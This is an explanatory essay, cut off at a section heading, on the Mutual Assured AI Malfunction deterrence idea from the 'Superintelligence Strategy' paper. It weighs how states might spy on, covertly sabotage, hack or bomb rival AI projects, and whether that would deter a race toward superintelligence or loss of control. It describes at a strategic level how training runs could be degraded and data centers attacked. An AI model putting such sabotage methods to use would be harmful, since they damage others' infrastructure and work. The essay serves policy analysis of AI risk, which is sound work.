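# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage as deterrent and fallback in the Superintelligence Strategy paper

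## What does the paper propose, and against which dangers?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff between great powers in which any state that tries to gain dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the term in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. MAIM has much narrower targets: data centers, the power plants that supply them, and training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model).

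Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, and advises the AI company xAI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper came out, and now leads AI at Meta. The three published a short version for general readers and a longer one for specialists. They posted the longer one on the preprint server arXiv in March 2025 and revised it in April, rewriting a sentence about sabotage that bears on what kind of claim MAIM is.

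Hendrycks explained the paper's timing in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare. He said that AI models trained to reason were improving quickly at software engineering and science, and that the competition between the United States and China had become much closer. He wanted governments to have something ready when they began to ask what to do.

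### What a rival would have to fear

Superintelligence Strategy defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in different ways but which often means AI about as capable as an ordinary person at intellectual work. The main danger it describes on the route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. In the paper's example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner runs 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Multiplying those numbers gives the labor of a million top researchers. Research does not speed up in proportion to labor, because experiments take computing time and many of the copies would pursue the same ideas. The paper therefore also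 considers a tenfold overall speed-up, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

If the state running the recursion keeps control of the result, it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting military dominance that cancels even its rivals' nuclear deterrents. This is a high bar, because nuclear powers can normally retaliate against any attack. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI could, for example, make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that works. The argument does not depend on any one of these. A rival government that let the project go ahead would have to bet its survival that superintelligence would yield no such breakthrough, and Hendrycks doubts that governments would take that bet.

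The state may also lose control of the AI system, meaning that humans can no longer direct or stop it. Hendrycks points out that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think a recursion might end that way. A runaway system would endanger every state, including those that had no part in building it.

A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the builders to keep control of the AI. MAIM depends on this inference. Superintelligence Strategy calls a project destabilizing when rivals believe it could lead to a strategic monopoly or a loss of control. Because this definition depends on what rivals believe, a government could provoke sabotage with a project that would never have produced superintelligence.

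Many dangerous capabilities fall outside this definition. Frazier suggested that superhuman skill at creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, but Hendrycks disagreed. He said such weapons appeal more to terrorists and weak states than to superpowers, so the superpowers share an interest in keeping the skill scarce. The paper deals with that danger by other means.

### The strategies the authors reject

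Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare their plan with three alternatives. One is a hands-off strategy, in which the government would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies would not have to test their models for weapons-related abilities, would sell chips to anyone who could pay, and would keep releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Supporters say that rules would slow American companies and help China win, and that AI favors defenders over attackers. Superintelligence Strategy rejects this approach as neither credible nor coherent as a security policy, because it would make the same abilities available to terrorists and hostile states.

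A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when tests showed that a model had some hazardous ability such as hacking. Superintelligence Strategy objects that armed forces want exactly those abilities. Even a signed treaty would fail without verification by inspection, sensors or other agreed means, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself. The paper adds that states will break such treaties unless a threat of force backs them.

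The third alternative is monopoly, and its best-known form is a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a US congressional commission had recommended in November 2024. The government would gather chips and leading researchers in a remote compound and try to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Superintelligence Strategy predicts that rivals would see the compound by satellite and attack it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a project on that scale could not stay secret, because people would notice an enormous data center in the desert and the disappearance of several hundred top researchers. Many of those researchers have family in rival countries or would fail a security clearance, so a locked-down project would lose much of its talent. The plan also assumes a comfortable lead over China, which Hendrycks no longer thought the United States could count on.

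Two of these three objections depend on sabotage. Superintelligence Strategy argues that an AI Manhattan Project would fail because rivals would sabotage it, and that a moratorium would fail because nobody is prepared to sabotage the project of a state that cheats. If sabotage were harder than the paper assumes, the case against a monopoly would rest mainly on the risk of losing control, and the case against a moratorium would apply equally to any agreement that MAIM was supposed to back.

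### Deterrence, nonproliferation, competitiveness

Superintelligence Strategy proposes a plan with three parts. MAIM belongs to the part on deterrence, in which the great powers would discourage one another from destabilizing projects by threatening to disable those projects. The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile actions that runs from espionage to strikes on data centers. "Maiming attack" is the paper's term for any attack, digital or physical, on a rival's AI project.

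Nonproliferation concerns terrorists and rogue states, which the authors do not think anyone can reliably deter. The authors want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like uranium, by recording who owns each chip, inspecting data centers, and using tamper-evident cameras and chips that report their location. Developers would guard model weights against theft. They would also build models that refuse to help with catastrophic crimes, much as companies that synthesize DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

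Competitiveness covers the areas in which states may still race. Superintelligence Strategy recommends that the United States make more of its own advanced chips, because it depends on Taiwan for them. It also recommends adopting AI in the armed forces and writing laws for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Hendrycks expects rivalry to continue at full speed in robotics, drones and chipmaking, and he does not expect companies to slow down voluntarily.

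The first two parts of the strategy conflict over how secure laboratories should be. Nonproliferation requires them to be secure against theft by terrorists, but deterrence requires that a rival superpower still be able to watch and disrupt them. Hendrycks openly accepts this. He thinks protection against a superpower would take years, drive out the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend, and make the standoff less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which surveys ways governments might handle advanced AI and calls this one "Threat of Sabotage", describes the same narrow range of security: strong enough to keep AI from non-state actors, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's work. Whether any laboratory could deliberately keep its security within that range is an open question.

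### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterring someone means persuading them not to act by making them expect to regret it. This requires a credible threat, which means the other side believes that whoever makes it has both the means and the will to carry it out. It also requires a red line, an act that a state has said or hinted will bring a hostile response. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025), a primer from a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, stresses that the other side must also believe it will be safe if it holds back, a condition that hawks tend to neglect. Strategists call this belief assurance. It matters for MAIM because a state convinced that its AI projects will be attacked anyway has little reason to restrain them.

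The two main types of deterrence are denial and punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as border fortifications do. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the act succeeds, such as bombing the cities of any invader. MAD is pure deterrence by punishment. It depends on the ability to launch a second strike, meaning retaliation after an attack, which is why nuclear powers keep missiles in submarines that an enemy cannot find.

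MAIM threatens mostly denial, since a sabotaged project does not deliver superintelligence. Superintelligence Strategy also leaves room for threats against things other than AI, which would count as punishment. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, because a state that already has superintelligence may be out of reach. Carrying out the threat would thus be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming a greater danger later. The usual example of such an attack is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he uses the acronym largely as an allusion to nuclear deterrence, and that the broader idea is shared vulnerability, of the kind that already discourages China and the United States from taking down each other's power grids.

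### A forecast or a recommendation?

Readers of the paper have disagreed about whether the authors predict MAIM or want it, and there is good evidence for each reading.

In the abstract, the authors write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, and in the body of the paper they call it the default regime. In the FAQ they deny advocating attacks. These statements sound like prediction, but the authors are inconsistent about the timing. In the executive summary, states are only approaching such a dynamic. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the paper the week it was released, MAIM will become the default once nations recognize the possibility. Two weeks later Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be at some later point, and that he did not think the idea was yet on China's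 radar.

These statements are consistent if "already" refers to data centers' exposure and "later" to governments' willingness to exploit it. Hendrycks expects governments to become willing as more leaders adopt what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the view that AI is very powerful and that mass automation may arrive this decade. Because deterrence requires governments to be willing as well as able to sabotage data centers, Hendrycks's account implies that MAIM was not yet operating when he and his co-authors called it the default.

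There is equally clear evidence that MAIM is a recommendation. The same TIME article calls it a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage". It argues that the United States must make clear that destabilizing projects will provoke retaliation, and should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organization, presents deterrence as one of three core strategies for safe superintelligence and urges policymakers to put them into action. Much of this work would be unnecessary if MAIM were already in place.

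In the executive summary of version 1 of "Superintelligence Strategy", states seeking to secure their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In version 2, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The revision replaces an act with a threat and narrows the target from any competitor to projects that endanger others. Both changes supply the assurance that deterrence requires, which is that a state can stay safe by not starting a destabilizing project. If its rivals attacked every competing project, it would gain nothing by restraint. The abstract of version 2 still describes a bid for dominance as being "met with preventive sabotage by rivals".

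The denial in the frequently asked questions does not settle the matter either. A threat has no credibility if nobody would carry it out, so anyone who advises a government to make this one is also advising it to prepare for the attack and be ready to go through with it, even without recommending the attack itself.

The paper's critics also differ on whether MAIM is a proposal or a forecast. *Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats it as a proposed regime and asks what it would need in order to work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats it as a forecast and collects the arguments for and against each of its premises (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The political scientist Erica Lonergan treats it as a strategy that the paper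 puts forward (Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*).

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published in September 2025, is the clearest statement of MAIM from its proponents. It predicts that capable states will threaten to sabotage projects that seem to endanger their survival, and it recommends measures to turn this impulse into stable deterrence. In this version, MAIM combines a forecast with a recommendation, and either can fail on its own. States might feel the impulse to sabotage, but no measures might be enough to make deterrence stable. Or they might never feel it strongly enough to act, in which case a government that followed the advice would create the confrontation it had hoped to manage.

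### Three jobs for sabotage

Much of the confusion arises because sabotage serves several purposes in the paper. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the argument, rivals would "threaten or employ" sabotage to "deter or disrupt" a project. Deterring a project is different from disrupting it, and the paper adds a third purpose in its remarks about treaties.

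Sabotage works as a deterrent if the threat of it stops leaders from racing, so that no attack is needed. They must believe an attack is likely enough, and would be damaging enough, that racing isn't worthwhile. Even an untested cyberweapon could deter them if they feared it.

Sabotage can serve to enforce an agreement. Superintelligence Strategy faults the voluntary moratorium for having no force behind it, and Hendrycks has suggested that states could use their ability to maim each other's projects as leverage to obtain inspections. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis recalls an earlier and blunter form of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Such enforcement needs agreed terms and a way to establish that somebody has broken them. Deterrence can work with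 less, because a rival may hold back if it is unsure which actions would provoke sabotage.

Once threats have failed, sabotage as a last resort has to stop a project already under way. The authors expect some leaders would then consider physical attacks on data centers, though they think such attacks will probably prove unnecessary. At this stage the rival's fear of sabotage no longer helps, so the attack must work, and the delay must last long enough for something else to happen. A cyberattack that delays a rival by two weeks might serve very well as a warning but be almost useless as a last resort.

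## What could states do to a rival's AI project, and would it stop the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arranges the hostile actions open to a state on an escalation ladder with five rungs. A government would begin with espionage and climb only if milder measures failed. The paper marks a threshold between each rung and the next, past which the conflict becomes more serious and harder to deny. It offers the ladder as an example, which rival governments would have to adapt and make clear to one another.

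| Rung | Examples | Threshold a state crosses to reach it | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and buildings | None | Hidden unless the victim finds it |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Covert sabotage | The victim may blame ordinary faults |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centers or their power plants, deleting code | Overt sabotage | The damage is plain, the culprit perhaps not |
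| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | Kinetic (the military term for physical force) | Plain to everyone |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Broader hostilities | Open conflict |

### Spying and covert sabotage

A government can use espionage to learn what to attack and whether an attack is justified, but spying does not itself slow a project down. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is easy, because at most AI companies a spy agency would need only one undiscovered flaw in common phone or office-messaging software. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise call security at most laboratories remarkably lax. The agency can lose this access without warning if a developer fixes the flaw or moves its most sensitive work to isolated machines.

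The ladder puts the theft of model weights a rung above espionage, although spies would do the stealing. A reader defending the paper gave a reason in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a critique by IAPS researchers Wildeford and Delaney. The reader argued that the gap between a rival's AI and a state's own threatens that state, and that a stolen model narrows the gap. Theft therefore helps against a strategic monopoly, but it does much less about loss of control, because the original project carries on and a second government now has the dangerous model too.

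Covert sabotage is meant to make a project fail in a way that looks like bad luck. A state could plant or blackmail insiders to tamper with the weights, the training data or the factories that make AI chips. Hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, so engineers may not suspect an attack.

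In his critique for MIRI, Abecassis doubts that such an attack could do lasting damage. Developers measure a model's performance closely throughout training and save copies as they go, so they can restart from the last good copy if something goes wrong. Suppose saboteurs corrupt a 90-day run on day 30 and the engineers notice on day 45. With a clean copy from day 30, the engineers lose 15 days of work plus the time it takes to find and remove the fault. A cruder attack would do more harm per day, but the engineers would catch it sooner.

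To delay a project by months, saboteurs must either cause damage that is large enough to matter but small enough to escape notice, or sabotage the project repeatedly. Such damage may be possible, since a company that blamed its own methods for a weak model could spend a long time fixing the wrong thing. But neither Abecassis nor "Superintelligence Strategy" offers a measured case, and they disagree about covert sabotage because they differ on how quickly engineers would notice it.

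### Open cyberattacks and the example of Stuxnet

If subtle methods proved too weak, a state could launch cyberattacks on a data center's chip-cooling systems or nearby power plants, and accept that the victim would notice. Superintelligence Strategy recommends that governments invest in this kind of attack above all, because effective cyberattacks would spare them from considering missiles.

Abecassis objects that one piece of malicious software would not reach all of a country's AI hardware, because the hardware comes in different makes and belongs to different organizations. Once the attack became obvious, operators could protect the remaining machines by simple means, such as switching them off. He concludes that such an attack would probably only slow the project.

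Both sides cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a model of covert sabotage. It broke machines in a guarded underground plant, and for months the operators did not know why. But Abecassis points out that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, or roughly 1,000 out of 9,000.

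David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Iran replaced the broken machines and later installed thousands more. Stuxnet also lost most of its value once security researchers identified it in 2010 and Iran knew what to look for, so a state can't count on using a secret weapon of this kind twice.

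### AI hackers and AI-written proofs

Progress in AI helps both cyberattackers and defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage over the defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids. AI systems are also getting better at hacking, and a government could use them to find weaknesses in a rival's data centers faster than its own experts would.

AI models have begun to help defenders with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, in a form that a computer can check. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could make the method practical for ordinary software. A proof that a program is free of memory errors rules out one of the most common ways to break into a computer.

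The gain is narrow so far, because a proof covers only the stated property of one component. It doesn't protect against flaws in a data center's other software, badly chosen settings, stolen passwords or bribed employees. An attacker needs only one way in, so for now the growth in AI hacking probably helps saboteurs more than the proofs hinder them.

That could change as proofs get easier to produce. The developer closest to superintelligence would also have the best AI for finding and closing its own security holes, so its systems might become hard to hack just when its rivals most wanted to hack them. Rivals could still use insiders or physical force. But better software security would remove some of the intermediate steps on the escalation ladder and force a government to choose sooner between bombing the project and tolerating it.

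### Strikes on data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly too fast and maneuver too much for existing defenses. There was little experience to draw on when they wrote this, but the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on February 28, 2026, has provided some.

In early March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and further damage from the water used to put out fires (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack, citing Amazon's support for the US military. The drones were much simpler weapons than the missiles Superintelligence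 Strategy envisions.

Repairs have been slow. At the end of April, AWS expected recovery in the Emirates to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers kept apart so that one accident cannot disable them all. In September, six months after the strikes, the company gave up on some of the recovery. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was in effect offline. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS's backup design could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only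 in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

The buildings stayed out of use for more than half a year, but most of the customers were working again long before that. AWS told them to move, and most restored their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

This supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument that owners can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training to other sites. But moving a training run for a frontier model is harder than moving a company's website or a bank's records, because the run needs a great many of the best chips, closely linked, and few places have them to spare. Justin Copie, who heads a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. A government determined to continue could take over capacity that serves ordinary customers. That would be expensive and unpopular,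 but a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably do it.

In a second case from the same war, an airstrike on April 6, 2026 hit the information technology center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reported that the center supported Iran's national AI platform. In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. An economics professor there told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

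Neither attacker said it was trying to stop superintelligence, so neither attack was a maiming attack in the paper's sense. Israel said its targets were military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. But states have now bombed data centers in wartime, and Iran openly targeted a commercial cloud company. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people regard missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. A year later that was less obviously true, at least between countries already at war.

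### How many targets?

The highest rung includes large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against things unrelated to AI. Carrying out either would start or widen a war. The sheer number of targets might stop a government at this level.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the threat is not believable, because a government would have to risk nuclear war to carry it out against a rival's AI project. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US armed forces, had made the same criticism in an earlier essay.

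His figure assumes that the attacker must disable most of a country's AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an attacker only has to find and disable the few sites that one project depends on. They say frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground.

Both descriptions can be accurate at different times. On the first day, a handful of strikes might stop a training run. To keep it stopped, the attacker would have to hit each site the owner moved the work to, and in a country with hundreds of data centers the list of targets would grow. The number of targets depends on how long the delay has to last and how well developers can split a training run among distant sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect such splitting to become easier, and each improvement would make strikes less effective.

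### Could a state protect its project?

A state seeking dominance might try to harden its AI project by burying, dispersing, duplicating or securing it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state could do this well enough. They focus on burial because it would be the obvious defense against missiles.

By one estimate, an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which adds several years. It would cost several hundred billion dollars, including some money that would otherwise have bought chips. Engineers have cooled small computing centers underground, but the largest supercomputer in the world would give off far more heat. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the cavern would be prohibitively difficult. Building underground would not protect the project from hackers or disloyal employees. Rivals could also sabotage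 the site during construction, or threaten other things the state valued until it abandoned the project.

The argument from cost looks weaker than it did in 2025. Haranas reports that Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. At that rate, one company would spend several hundred billion dollars in about two years, and a superpower that feared for its survival could raise that much too.

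The argument from time has held up much better. If a government spends several extra years building underground, its rivals can use those years to get ahead with ordinary data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that near-term defenses of any kind would take so much time and effort that the developer would become less competitive. This argument is strongest in a close race, because a state with a long lead, or one that had started digging before anyone was paying attention, would have less to lose from the delay.

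States can also harden data centers by dispersing them, which *Superintelligence Strategy* says little about. The Emirates are considering both burial and dispersal. Their plan to build an AI campus with American companies called for 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, on a single ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the plan told Reuters that officials were revising it because of the war, and four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

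Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and some underground construction. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule.

An Iranian threat had strengthened the case for dispersal. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed where the first part of the campus, known as Stargate UAE, was under construction, and threatened to attack it. The location had not been public, and two of Reuters's sources confirmed that it was near an air base that hosts American troops. This supports the claim in Superintelligence Strategy that projects of this size cannot stay hidden, but the Emirati response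 is a reason to doubt that they will remain exposed to attack.

The Emirates are protecting themselves against Iranian drones, and their concrete might do little against a superpower's missiles. Their measures still matter for MAIM because they show a country dispersing its AI hardware as an ordinary wartime precaution, without any bid for dominance, and other governments can do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that hardening might upset the standoff and recommends that states agree not to do it, while *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient.

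### What attacks did to nuclear programs

States have a longer record of attacking one another's nuclear programs. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken MAIM to the American effort to keep Iran from building a bomb.

Israel's bombing destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started running, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program, but it is hard to say how much of that delay the bombing caused. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi side, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the effects were mixed. She found that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program that had not existed before and that had come close to succeeding by 1991.

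In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and on June 22 the United States bombed the three most important, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Officials disagreed about how far the strikes set Iran back. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency of only a few months. A week later the Pentagon said one to two years, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects the last three estimates.

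Some of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Grossi was talking about when enrichment could restart. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, spoke of years, but she meant the time needed to rebuild all three sites. The attackers cared about a third measure, the time Iran would need to build a bomb. According to JNS (2026), US intelligence put that at three to six months before the strikes and nine to twelve months afterward, so the strikes added about six months.

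In May 2026, after two more months of war, the estimate had not changed, according to The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. This is limited evidence about what bombing can do, because the new attacks mostly targeted conventional forces.

What survived the bombing could help Iran rebuild its nuclear program. At the IAEA's last count, Iran still had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that airstrikes do not erase technical knowledge. It describes a fast way for Iran to rebuild by restarting its remaining centrifuges, building new ones and bringing an undeclared site into operation. This would work only if a good deal went right for Iran and there were no further airstrikes.

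More than a year later, Iran did not seem to have taken that route. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that he had no evidence of repairs at the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But he had little way of knowing about anything new, because his inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's program for over a year, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported in September. That same month a report raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). So the bombing may have kept the known sites out of use while making the program much harder to monitor.

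An AI project is harder to hide than a nuclear one, which helps an attacker, but its results can be harder to destroy. A frontier training run needs so much electricity that its owner can hardly conceal it in a tunnel, whereas a few hundred centrifuges fit in a modest hall. Iran had one stockpile of enriched uranium, which took years to make and which it had to move by truck. An AI project's most valuable product is its model's weights, a set of numbers that the developer can copy to a dozen places before an attack, so destroying the building need not destroy any of the work already done.

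### Stopping a project or delaying it

Abecassis has watched sabotage play out in tabletop exercises such as Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He had not seen a game in which even unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development.

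He admits that this is a limited sample. A more basic problem is that someone running a tabletop exercise has to decide how much damage a cyberattack does, so the results partly reflect what the organizers already believed. The games are better evidence of how people behave. The players readily chose sabotage, and being sabotaged did not persuade them to give up.

A physical strike would probably delay a project longer than any lower step on the escalation ladder. According to Superintelligence Strategy, building a data center underground takes three to five times as long as usual, which adds several years. These figures suggest that an ordinary data center takes about a year to build. Stargate UAE is consistent with this estimate, since construction began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. An owner with the money and the chips could therefore replace a destroyed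 data center in about a year, and might need only weeks if it already had another suitable site running.

The chips may be the harder part to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of top AI chips for months or even years, because the supply chain is easy to disrupt. This is their strongest reply on rebuilding, because an attacker that destroyed a project's chips and then kept it from buying more could delay it for much longer than construction alone would. Blocking supplies alone would work slowly, because the chips already installed would keep running. It would also hurt many countries besides the target, because so much of the world's advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan.

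Whether such delays are long enough depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears a rival's strategic monopoly, it needs enough time to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney placed China six months behind in 2025. A country that far behind could draw level by halting the leader for six months, provided that its own project kept going. But the victim has every reason to sabotage that project in return. If each side sets the other back by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and both arrive later, much as in Abecassis's exercises. If the attacker instead fears loss of control, catching up does not help. The delay is then useful only if people use the extra time well, such as by finding better ways to control AI or negotiating limits on it.

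Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and they do not promise to stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilizing development for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. They add that sabotage is useful even if a rival keeps racing, because protecting a project uses up resources that would otherwise go into research.

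That standard is more modest than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction implies, but it is still demanding. The evidence so far suggests that a single successful attack on an AI project would delay it by a few weeks to about a year, or longer if the attacker could also cut off its supply of chips. To gain several years, a state would probably have to attack repeatedly and keep finding where the work had moved. The United States and Israel could bomb Iran again because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and each has data centers that the other could hit in return.

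## Would the threat of sabotage persuade a state not to race?

Even sabotage that would achieve little could deter a government that feared it. The argument that MAIM would prevent a race has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. Rival governments will see this coming.
3. They would rather risk a conflict than accept another state's dominance.
4. They are able to sabotage the project.
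5. A government that is thinking of racing therefore expects to fail, and holds back.

In a review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates the odds of a similar chain of steps, with the United States racing and China making the threats. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would mount attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

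These are one researcher's judgments, and they leave out the outcome MAIM's proponents most want, in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing. China would then have nothing to attack, so Delaney's second condition would not be met. His figure is therefore closer to the odds that sabotage slows a race than to the odds that fear of sabotage prevents one.

The fourth step has the most physical evidence, which points to delay more than to a lasting halt. The other steps depend on what governments believe and what they are willing to risk.

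### Would sole possession bring dominance?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt it. The gap between countries might stay small, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when the United States led but progress was slow enough for others to absorb. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model. Nuclear powers could also probably protect their missiles well enough to retaliate, however good an attacker's AI was. In his later review for IAPS, Delaney explains that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off every outside network. Even a speculative attack, such as swarms of tiny drones that block missile launchers, would probably miss some launchers, and dozens of warheads might survive.

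Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap. He does not expect much greater intelligence to bring equally great gains in biology or strategy, because both involve so much complexity and chance. Scientists would still have to test new discoveries, and factories would need time to turn them into products. He concludes that there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

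Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into a very large one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AIs take over the research, which then runs ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has done work that would have taken five years at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that all these companies are mistaken.

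This answers the point about small gaps well, because human researchers produced the steady progress of 2022 to 2025, which may be a poor guide to research by machines. It answers the point about nuclear weapons less well, because even after five years of AI research, a state would still have to build a missile defense and install it over a continent while the other side watches. Mazarr's argument about unevenness also has a weakness, since a breakthrough in one field, such as tracking submarines, might be enough.

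None of these writers can show whether sole possession would bring dominance. MAIM depends on what rivals believe, so the second step matters more than the first.

### Do rival governments expect it?

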